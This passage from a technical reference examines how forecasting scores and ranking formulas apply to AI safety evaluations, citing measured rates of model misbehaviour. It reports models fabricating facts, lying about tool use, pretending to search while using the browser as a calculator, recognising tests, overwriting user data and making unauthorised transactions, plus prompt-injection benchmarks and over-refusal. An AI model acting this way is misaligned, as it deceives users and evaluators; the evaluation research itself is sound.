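These results are a reason to give more weight to the p = 0.5 column in the interest-rate comparison. But the variogram score still misses errors that shift all the variables by the same amount, and Alexander, Han and Meng insist on also testing each variable separately.

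### When the decision depends on a portfolio

An investor who holds many stocks gains or loses according to the return on the whole portfolio. Analysts often choose between risk models by scoring their joint forecasts of the individual stocks' returns. Diks and Fang (2020), in *Comparing density forecasts in a risk management context*, argue that this can be a mistake, because a better joint forecast doesn't necessarily give a better forecast of the portfolio's return. They show this with theoretical distributions and daily returns on US stocks, concentrating on losses, which matter most to a risk manager.

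The two constructed forecasts show how this can happen. Suppose the variables are the returns on two stocks, and an investor puts half the money in each. If the correlation is r, the variance of the portfolio's return is (1 + r)/2, or 0.9 at the true correlation of 0.8. The independent forecast gives 0.5, which is too low, and the wide forecast gives 2.25 × 0.9 = 2.025, which is too high. The earlier formula for one variable gives the losses, with s now the ratio of the forecast standard deviation to the true one. The table also includes an investor who bets on the difference between the two stocks.

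| What the log score covers | Independent forecast | Wide forecast | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both returns jointly | 0.51 | 0.26 | Wide |
| Portfolio with half in each stock | 0.11 | 0.13 | Independent |
| Difference between the two returns | 0.40 | 0.13 | Wide |

The wide forecast is clearly better as a joint forecast but slightly worse for the investor who holds both stocks. In this example, the joint loss is the sum of the loss on the portfolio's return and the loss on the difference between the two stocks' returns, because the two quantities are independent. About four fifths of the independent forecast's joint loss comes from the difference, which doesn't affect an investor who holds equal amounts of both stocks.

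Dependence still matters to that investor because the correlation affects the spread of the portfolio's returns and the chance of a large loss. It doesn't affect the average return, because the portfolio's return is a weighted sum, just as it doesn't affect expected harm under an additive loss. The independent forecast implies that the portfolio will lose more than 1.16 on 5% of days, but it will actually do so on 11%. The wide forecast puts the 5% threshold at a loss of 2.34, which the portfolio will exceed on only 0.7% of days. A bank that fears running out of capital might prefer the wide forecast because it is cautious, even though that forecast's log score for the portfolio is slightly worse.

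The lesson is to score the quantity the decision depends on. For an investor with a fixed portfolio, that is the portfolio's return, and for a risk manager it may be only the worst losses. For Gerard and Nimark's central bank, it is whether inflation and growth will both be below average. If those were the two variables in the example, the true probability would be 40%. The independent forecast gives 25%, while the wide forecast gives the correct 40%, because doubling or halving the spread of both variables doesn't change how often both fall below average.

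Joint scores are more useful when a forecaster doesn't know how people will use the forecast. A correct joint forecast gives the right distribution for every portfolio. But when every available forecast is flawed, the best one for a particular portfolio may not be the best overall.

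## Whether forecasting scores can be applied to safety tests

A safety test produces outcomes but no forecast, so an evaluator must decide what counts as the forecast before applying a forecasting score. The evaluator could treat the test result as a forecast of how the model will behave once people use it, or treat the model's behaviour as the forecast and harmlessness as the outcome. The evaluator could also skip the forecasting scores and use only the forecasters' check for hidden dependence.

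### Predicting behaviour after release

Suppose an evaluator predicts that a new model will produce hateful content in 25 of every 100,000 replies. Anyone who later counts the hateful replies in real use can score that forecast, so proper scoring rules reward an honest forecast.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. A language model then checked each new reply for each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same checks on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations.

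They scored each forecast with a version of the log score. If the forecast rate is p, and K of N real replies show the misbehaviour, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where lower is better. They then averaged the scores over the categories.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got 12 of them right. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, got 7 right. But on the average score for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

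The table shows why. All rates are per 100,000 replies, and a positive number in the last column means the simulation scored worse than the "no change" forecast.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation | No change | Actual | Score difference (× 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
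| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Sum over all 20 | | | | +64.6 |

The log score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast. But the fabricated facts category decided the comparison, because the simulation would have won without it. Extremism barely affected the score, although its actual rate was more than three times the forecast. An evaluator who cares more about severe misbehaviour would have to weight the categories differently.

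Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before the release, but they scored forecasts from an improved simulation, which they ran after the release and before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the rival forecasts. One error had made the simulation look better than a forecast of "no change".

This is still marginal scoring, because it adds up one score per category. But the checks all apply to the same reply, so OpenAI could also forecast and score combinations of categories. The 20 actual rates add up to 1,444 per 100,000 and the largest is 322, so between 0.32% and 1.44% of replies could contain at least one misbehaviour. The same formula could score a forecast of that share.

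There is also enough data to study some pairs. If fabricating facts and misrepresenting completed work were independent, about 6 of the 700,000 replies would show both. If every reply that misrepresented work also fabricated facts, about 1,800 would show both.

Rare failures are harder to measure. OpenAI says in its research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

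Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to extrapolate to such failures. They estimated the probability p that each test query would produce a harmful answer, and converted it to −log(−log p). The highest of these values rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. However, the small and large sets came from the same query generator, so this check shows that the forecasts can hold at a larger scale, but doesn't test whether they hold for real users' queries.

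Scoring a forecast requires measuring the outcome in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains new forecasts, such as that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies will violate the harassment policy. But OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation so much.

Outsiders face a bigger obstacle because they don't have the real conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, though the forecasts may still be useful. An outside evaluator could make such forecasts for any company's model, but only the company could supply the actual rates to score them against.

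### Treating the model's behaviour as the forecast

A tempting shortcut avoids the need for data from real use. The evaluator measures the harm in each reply from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible), treats the model's distribution of harm as the forecast, and sets the outcome to 0. With one metric, the energy score is then

E|X| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are the harm in two independent replies and a lower score is supposed to mean a safer model.

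A steady model that does harm of 0.1 in every reply scores 0.10, because its replies never differ. An erratic model does harm of 1 in a tenth of its replies and none in the rest. Its average harm is also 0.1, but two of its replies differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The formula subtracts half of that, 0.09, from the average harm, so the erratic model scores 0.01. It therefore looks ten times safer, though both models do the same harm on average.

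| Behaviour | Average harm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 0.1 every time | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Harm of 1 in 10% of replies | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Harm of 1 in 20% of replies | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Harm of 1 in 30% of replies | 0.3 | 0.09 |

A model that does harm of 1 with probability p scores p − p(1 − p) = p². It therefore beats the steady model if it does the worst possible harm in less than √0.1, or about 32%, of its replies.

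An equivalent formula for the CRPS, which Pic and colleagues give as a sum over thresholds, shows what goes wrong. With the outcome fixed at 0, the two quantities are

score = ∫ P(harm > z)² dz and average harm = ∫ P(harm > z) dz.

Squaring a probability shrinks it, and small probabilities shrink the most proportionally, so rare disasters barely affect the score. If the worst possible harm counts as 1, a model that causes it once in 1,000 replies and is otherwise harmless has an average harm of 0.001 but a score of 0.000001.

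The energy score works as designed, but its spread term is meant for outcomes that vary, and here the evaluator has fixed the outcome at zero. Because the score is strictly proper, it guarantees only that a perfectly harmless model gets the best score. As Pic and colleagues point out, strict propriety guarantees nothing about forecasts that are close to the best one. A model that does some harm can, at best, be close.

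Adding a second metric creates further problems. The next table uses two checks, each coded 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the outcome is (0, 0).

| Model | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Fails both checks together in 10% of episodes | 0.014 | 0 |
| Fails each check in 10% of episodes, never both | 0.026 | 0.04 |
| Fails both checks in every episode | 1.41 | 0 |

The variogram score depends only on the gap between the two results, so a model that fails everything gets a perfect 0. The energy score does not have this flaw, but it rates the model whose failures coincide as better, whether or not failing both tests at once is disastrous.

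An evaluator could repair the energy score by dropping the spread term. With one metric, the score then becomes the average harm, which needs no forecasting theory. With two, it becomes the average distance from (0, 0). A double failure is at distance √2 = 1.41, so the second failure adds only 41% as much harm as the first. That weighting might be reasonable for some products, but it comes from the distance formula rather than from any study of how the failures affect people.

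*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) makes better use of the idea that behaviour is a distribution by comparing a model's responses with its earlier ones. It calculates the distance between them using measures such as total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A large distance suggests that the model has changed since its last test. It can't show whether the model has become safer, because swapping the old and new responses gives the same distance.

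### Shuffling the results of a safety test

The shuffling test that Howard and Barnes used on sea-level forecasts carries over more easily. It needs a table of outcomes and a rule for how bad each combination is, but no forecast. An evaluator could apply it as follows:

1. Run a model through a set of episodes and mark every episode on every metric. Put the results in a table with one row per episode and one column per metric.
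2. Choose a measure of loss beforehand, such as 1 for any episode with at least one failure and 0 for the rest, and average it over the episodes.
3. Shuffle each column separately. The pass rates stay the same, but failures now coincide only by chance.
4. Calculate the average loss again, and repeat the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times.
5. Do this for every model, then compare the ranking by actual loss with the ranking by average shuffled loss.

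If the rankings agree, the separate pass rates were enough to order the models. If they differ by more than chance can explain, dependence between the metrics changed the order.

The two agents at the start of this reference each resisted 90% of injections and refused 80% of harmful requests. After shuffling, each would have at least one failure in 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% of episodes on average. The actual figures were 20% for model A and 30% for model B, so the whole gap between them comes from dependence between the two metrics.

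When the loss depends only on whether an episode passes every check, the average over shuffles is exactly the product of the pass rates. Cao, Zeng and colleagues published enough data to calculate that product, as did Cao, Driouich and Thomas, so readers can already do part of the test on the agents those researchers tested. Shuffling also shows how much the loss would vary by chance, and it works for losses that weight failures by severity.

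Some of the dependence between checks may come from differences in task difficulty. If a few tasks are very hard, a model will tend to fail several checks on them even if its failures on any one task are unrelated. An evaluator who runs each task many times can control for this by shuffling each check's results only among runs of the same task. This preserves the differences in difficulty, so any remaining change in the loss comes from failures that coincide within a run.

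An experiment with electricity forecasts shows why the evaluator has to choose the measure of loss with care. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) fitted a statistical model to solar-power data and treated the model as the truth. They then damaged its forecasts in known ways. The table shows how often each score detected the damage, in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

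| Damage | Loss of profit for the plants' owner | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

As expected, the CRPS did not detect the lost correlations at all. But the joint scores were poor at detecting the fault that cost the owner more. A safety evaluator who replaced the separate pass rates with one joint score could likewise miss a general rise in failures.

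### Outcomes from the same episode

The shuffling test needs several marks on the same response or episode, which benchmarks with separate prompts, such as HarmBench and XSTest, don't provide. An evaluator could pair their prompts in order and calculate a correlation, but a different pairing would give a different result. Dependence between such benchmarks is therefore undefined within a model, though their correlation across models can still be calculated.

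Separate pass rates can't replace the missing data, because many different joint outcomes fit the same rates. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for forecasts over time. For example, separate forecasts for each day don't determine an investor's chance of losing more than 5% in total over five days. But if an evaluator publishes the results of every episode, readers can calculate any pass rate from them.

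Published results sometimes come close to what readers need. OpenAI tested whether its models could finish coding tasks without overwriting a user's data. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting data in 88% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 83%, but each model both avoided overwriting and finished the task correctly in 44% of cases, so GPT-5.5's lead disappears when the task must also be completed.

A shuffling test would need the overall rate of correct work, with or without overwriting, which OpenAI did not publish. For Sol, this rate must be between 44% and 61%, because 44% of cases were correct without overwriting and at most the 17% with overwriting could also be correct. If the rate were 53%, correctness and avoiding overwriting would be independent. If it were lower, they would occur together more often than chance would predict, and if it were higher, less often.

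OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar gap. It reports rates for seven kinds of unintended outcome in simulated workplaces, and an overall rate. Without instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases but had an overall rate of 18.8%. The categories probably cover different sets of tasks, because one kind of failure can't be more common than all kinds together on the same tasks. A reader therefore can't tell from these rates how often two kinds of failure happened at once.

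### Hard test items and ordinary use

Shared episodes solve only part of the problem, because test items are seldom a random sample of real use. OpenAI built its difficult prompts around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The forecasting study shows how large this difference can be for GPT-5.4.

| Category | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Unsafe replies in real use |
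|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

Violence looks more than twice as common as sexual content in the test, but sexual content was eight times as common as violence in real use, so no single correction factor could convert the test rates into the real ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified at least 98.9% of the items in traditional evaluations as tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

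Selecting hard tasks can change the dependence between failures as well as their rates. Suppose a model fails each of two checks half the time on hard tasks, independently, and never fails on easy ones. A test with only hard tasks would show a correlation of zero. If 1% of real tasks are hard, the model fails each check on 0.5% of all tasks and fails both on 0.25%. That is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if the failures were independent across all tasks, and the correlation is 0.50. An evaluator who shuffled the results of the hard test to look for dependence would find none and could wrongly conclude that the separate rates were enough.

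### How many outcomes a joint score needs

A joint score can need a lot of data, even when the data is the right kind. Marcotte and colleagues measured how well several scores detect a faulty forecast as the number of variables, draws in the forecast and outcomes changes. They made each fault just large enough for the log score to detect it 80% of the time with 30 outcomes.

In one test, every pair of variables had the same positive correlation, but the forecast treated the variables as independent. The table gives the size of the correlation that the log score could detect.

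| Variables | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.206 | 0.068 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Extra variables help the log score because they add more pairs that reveal the fault, from 120 pairs with 16 variables to more than 8 million with 4,096. The other joint scores made much poorer use of that evidence. With 30 outcomes:

- The energy score reached 50% detection only with 16 variables and at least 8,192 draws. It reached 20% with up to 64 variables and at least 512 draws.
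- The variogram score reached 20% with up to 128 variables, however many draws the forecast had.
- The Dawid–Sebastiani score reached 80%, but only with 32 variables and 16,384 draws, and on the normally distributed data that suit it.

The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the log score. Marcotte and colleagues found that forecasting researchers often use far fewer. Six popular datasets have between 240 and 60,000 variables, but the usual tests on them cover 5 to 57 outcomes.

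Strong correlations are easier to detect. With 16 variables, 4,096 draws and 30 outcomes, all the joint scores approached perfect detection as the correlation grew, though the energy score did worse than the others at correlations of 0.4 or less.

These figures apply most directly to forecasts of behaviour after release. For a shuffling test on two pass/fail checks, a rough rule is that an evaluator needs

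n ≈ 7.85 / r²

episodes for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 31 episodes for a correlation of 0.5, 196 for 0.2 and 785 for 0.1.

The rule is too optimistic when failures are rare. If two checks each fail in 1% of episodes and their failures have a correlation of 0.2, both fail in about 0.21% of episodes. An evaluator would expect fewer than one such episode in 196, and would need about 2,400 episodes to expect five.

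Ranking two models takes more data than finding dependence in one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between models A and B (20% against 30%), an evaluator would need about 290 episodes per model. The opening example has only 100 per model, which gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −2 to 22 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the gap.

Fewer tasks may be needed if both models run on the same ones, because differences in difficulty then affect both models alike. OpenAI does this for single metrics. It compared GPT-5.5 Instant with an earlier model using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which one model passes and the other fails. An evaluator could apply the same test to a joint outcome, such as whether an episode passed every check.

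## How far published rankings move

Changing the formula that combines safety scores can change which model ranks first, but mainly when the top models are nearly tied. Most formulas that researchers have compared on the same results give similar rankings. Changing a metric, the test settings or the software around a model often shifts the rankings more.

### Re-ranking 18 models

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published agent-safety scores for 18 models without combining them into one score per model. The composites below are new calculations from their two-decimal figures. The data are a demanding test of formulas for combining metrics, because the three main benchmarks rank the models very differently. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are now outdated, so the results are useful only for what they show about the formulas.

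Start with the mean of balanced accuracy on R-Judge, robustness on InjecAgent and safety on AgentHarm. Amazon's Nova-Lite narrowly beats OpenAI's o3-mini:

- Nova-Lite: (0.79 + 0.88 + 0.76) / 3 = 0.81
- o3-mini: (0.76 + 0.87 + 0.77) / 3 = 0.80

Replacing balanced accuracy with specificity, the share of harmless records that a model clears, reverses them:

- Nova-Lite: (0.94 + 0.88 + 0.76) / 3 = 0.86
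- o3-mini: (0.97 + 0.87 + 0.77) / 3 = 0.87

The table shows six of the models, with their ranks among the 18 in brackets. The minimum is the lowest of the three scores, using balanced accuracy.

| Model | Mean with balanced accuracy | Mean with specificity | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-Lite | 0.81 (1) | 0.86 (2) | 0.76 (joint 1) |
| o3-mini | 0.80 (2) | 0.87 (1) | 0.76 (joint 1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 (3) | 0.69 (9) | 0.60 (joint 5) |
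| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.74 (4) | 0.74 (4) | 0.61 (4) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.70 (8) | 0.75 (3) | 0.62 (3) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.65 (11) | 0.72 (5) | 0.42 (11) |

Balanced accuracy is the better choice here because specificity ignores the unsafe records that a model misses. Switching from specificity to balanced accuracy reverses the order of 21 of the 153 pairs of models, and GPT-4.1 drops from third to ninth.

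Ranking models by their minimum score instead of their mean reverses the order of 22 pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash rises from eighth to third because none of its scores (0.78, 0.71 and 0.62) is very low. GPT-4.1 has a higher mean but ranks below it by minimum because its AgentHarm score is only 0.60. Using the geometric mean reverses only 6 pairs and leaves the top six in the same order.

The gap between Nova-Lite and o3-mini could easily be noise. They differ by about 1 percentage point on InjecAgent, where each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. They also differ by 1 point on AgentHarm, which has only 44 tasks. If each task were scored pass or fail, a score near 0.76 would have a standard error of about 6.4 points. AgentHarm gives partial credit, which can only lower that figure.

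Scores also depend on how invalid outputs are counted. Nova-Lite gave 9 invalid outputs on InjecAgent's 300 items and o3-mini gave none. Wang and colleagues exclude invalid outputs from the main score, but they also report a score that counts each one as a successful attack. Nova-Lite's robustness then falls from 88.3% to 85.7%, and its lead on the mean shrinks from 0.010 to about 0.001, which is smaller than the rounding in the published scores.

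Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 outputs were valid. Its mean ranks 14th when every model's invalid outputs are left out. It would rank joint seventh if all invalid outputs counted as safe and about 16th if they all counted as successful attacks.

None of these calculations, including the minimum, is a joint score, because they all start from each benchmark's total. The three benchmarks don't share items, so the data can't show whether accounting for failures in the same episode would change the order.

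### Studies that compared formulas

Three studies from 2026 tested how much their own rankings depended on the rule. Two of them measured ability, not safety.

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 6,438 test items to compare 26 models on long documents. They grouped the results into three categories and combined the category scores with a harmonic mean. Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean barely changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995 with the original and no model moving more than three places. Using each model's lowest category score changed the ranking more. For documents of up to about 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the correlation fell to 0.945 and one model moved seven places.

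The ranking also changed when Huang and colleagues extended the range of document lengths to a million tokens. Seven models moved by at least two places, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place, and GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth.

The second study covers 800 financial tasks that require a model to use outside tools. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, scored 13 models on nine metrics and ranked them by the mean. They then tried dropping each metric in turn, giving four groups of metrics equal weight, and replacing the mean with the median. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's tau, which is

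τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs reversed) / all pairs.

Tau was at least 0.974 in every case, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models reversed order. The same three models stayed at the top.

They did not rank the models by lowest score, which would have changed the leader. By mean score, GPT-5.4 comes third with 0.737, behind Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.788 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.750. But the lowest of GPT-5.4's nine scores is 0.578, while both Claude models score 0.530 on the rate of correct final answers, so GPT-5.4 would rank first by lowest score. A ranking that stays the same under several similar formulas may still change under a very different one.

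The remaining study, *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), does concern safety. It tested 12 models that accept both images and text on 14,135 harmful or sensitive requests in Korean. Some of the requests were adapted from a general English safety benchmark, and the rest cover risks specific to Korean culture. Two language models, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, judged whether each response was harmful.

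The main ranking counts a response as harmful if either judge flags it. The table compares this rule with three alternatives. The numbers of reversed pairs, out of 66, are calculated from the published values of Kendall's tau.

| A response is harmful if flagged by | Harmful, Korean-specific part | Pairs reversed | Harmful, general part | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge | 30.9% | – | 37.9% | – |
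| GPT-5 nano | 21.4% | 7 | 33.1% | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.3% | 5 | 24.0% | 16 |
| Both judges | 13.8% | 5 | 19.2% | 16 |

The same models came out most and least vulnerable under all four rules, but two of the rules reverse almost a quarter of the model pairs on the general part. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rule changes the harmful-response rates but not the order of the models, which is too strong for the models between the two extremes.

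The "either" and "both" rules are a form of joint scoring, because they depend on how often the judges flag the same response. On the Korean-specific part, at least one judge flags 21.4 + 23.3 − 13.8 = 30.9% of responses. But both judges measure the same harm, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator jointly scored two different kinds of failure.

### Why some rankings hold

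Let dᵢ be the first model's lead over the second on metric i, and wᵢ the weight on that metric. The first model's lead on a weighted mean is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ.

If one model scores at least as well as another on every metric, no weighted average will rank it lower, and neither will the geometric mean, harmonic mean or minimum. When each model leads on some metrics, the order depends on the size of those leads and on the rule used to combine the scores.

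Nova-Lite scores at least as high as eight of the other 17 models on each of balanced accuracy, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so it ranks level with or above them under all of these formulas. Its advantage over o3-mini depends on the weights. It leads by 0.03 on balanced accuracy and 0.01 on InjecAgent, and trails by 0.01 on AgentHarm. If the first two metrics have equal weight, o3-mini moves ahead once AgentHarm gets more than two thirds of the total.

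Rankings also hold when the models are far apart and the metrics broadly agree. Mean scores on the financial tasks ranged from 0.412 to 0.788, so most pairs' scores would have to change a lot before the models swapped places. On the long-document tests, rank correlations among seven of the measured abilities averaged 0.64. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. A model that does well on one is, if anything, slightly more likely to do badly on the other, so the ranking depends more on how the metrics are weighted.

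Adding a conflicting metric, such as refusal rate, can change a ranking substantially. In Kim and colleagues' results for the Korean-specific part, HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest rate of harmful responses but the highest rate of refusals.

| Model | Harmful | Refused | Harmless and not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X THINK | 10.4% | 51.0% | 38.6% to 49.0% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 32.6% | 6.0% | 61.4% to 67.4% |

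The last column shows a newly calculated joint outcome as a range. The lower limit assumes that no refusals are also harmful, and the upper limit assumes that as many as possible are. The two models' ranges don't overlap, so Ministral certainly ranks ahead on this measure, even though HyperCLOVA produced less than a third as many harmful responses.

The plain average of the harmless rate and the non-refusal rate also puts Ministral ahead, by 80.7% to 69.3%, so this reversal doesn't depend on joint scoring. The order changes because refusals count against a model. That choice is debatable, because many of the requests are harmful and refusing them may be the right response. Kim and colleagues prefer harmless answers that don't evade the question, and they found that the models that refused most on their test also tended to refuse safe requests on OR-Bench. But a buyer worried about serious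 misuse could still reasonably choose HyperCLOVA.

### Test settings

Evaluators make many choices before they have any scores to combine. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) varied four of them: the prompt wording, the randomness of the model's answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the method of reading the answer. They compared three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five safety-related benchmarks.

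Each pair of models was compared in every configuration. The table gives the percentage of configurations in which the less frequent winner scored higher, for the pair where that percentage was largest. This percentage can't exceed 50%. The table also gives the number of different orders in which the three models finished.

| Benchmark | Configurations | Wins for the less usual winner | Orders seen, out of 6 |
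|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen (hateful content) | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

An evaluator could get any of the six possible rankings of the three models on XSTest without changing the questions or the models. Only five of those rankings were possible without the most random of the three answer settings.

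Part of the instability comes from mixing two methods of reading a model's answers, one based on what it writes and the other on comparing the probabilities it assigns to fixed options. On TruthfulQA, using only written answers lowers the 47.9% to 36.1%. Using only probabilities lowers it to zero, and all 12 configurations then rank the models in the same order. Fixing the method can make a ranking stable, but this stability doesn't show that the method is right.

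The choice of evaluation software can change scores just as much. Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its score varied by 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, partly because the packages scored different things under the same benchmark name.

The problem may be smaller for leading models than these results suggest. The three models are small and similar in size, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form that fits on consumer hardware. Stronger models that differ more from one another might keep the same ranking across the same settings.

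### Faults in the scoring software

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. The benchmarks measure knowledge and skill, so a high score doesn't mean a model is safe. But safety tests prompt models, extract their answers and mark them in much the same way.

In the most striking case, a benchmark's software stopped each answer at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so the software recorded a blank answer. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before marking raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

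The researchers then ran ten models with standardised prompts, answer settings and marking rules, but didn't change the questions or the skills they were meant to test. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

Berriche and colleagues also compared two pairs of very similar tasks from different benchmarks. The same ten models ranked quite differently on the two tasks in each pair, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other. They attribute this largely to different scoring rules, such as whether a partly correct answer earns credit.

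A blank answer caused by a line break is a mistake an evaluator can correct, but choosing between a mean and a minimum is a value judgement.

### Random variation and agent software

Random variation in the test items matters less for a whole ranking than for two models that are nearly tied. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the items of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. On each benchmark, the new rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original. A model in the top quarter stayed there in 79% of samples on AgentHarm and in 87% to 90% on the other two benchmarks. These results don't cover variation between runs, because the researchers ran each model only once per benchmark.

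Li and colleagues also tried three samples of TruthfulQA questions, each with 80% of the items. In the four configurations they checked, the models ranked in the same order across samples, apart from one tie. Changing the configuration had a much larger effect.

Agent scores also vary with the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 capability benchmarks for agents. They defined reliability as the share of score variation that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked, so a perfectly reliable ranking scores 1.

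| What the leaderboard ranks | Reliability across benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A model together with its scaffold | 0.935 to 0.994 |
| The model alone, across scaffolds | 0.148 to 0.841 |

A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide for someone buying a complete agent but a poor one for someone choosing a model to use with different software.

More test items can't fully solve this. Let M be the variance due to lasting differences between models, and S the variance that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds better. With a scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the model ranking is at most

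M / (M + S/a).

If M and S are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two or 0.80 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on the benchmarks they studied.

Testing a wider range of tasks can help more. For rankings meant to cover many kinds of agent work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one was projected to raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Safety evaluators may face a trade-off, because using separate benchmarks makes the average more reliable but leaves no shared episodes on which to score several metrics jointly.

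### Scoring the same episodes both ways

The most direct test would be to score the same episodes from a safety leaderboard on each metric separately and on all metrics jointly, then compare the two rankings. A systematic search for leaderboards with suitable data is still needed. The closest comparisons so far are the agent tests described earlier, in which multiplying the separate rates ranked the models in the same order as measuring the joint rate.

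KSAFE-MM may already contain some of the needed data, because every response has two harm verdicts and a refusal mark. A table with one row per response would let readers count exactly how many responses were both harmless and not refused, instead of only estimating a range. It would also let them check whether the overlap between marks changes the order of the other models.
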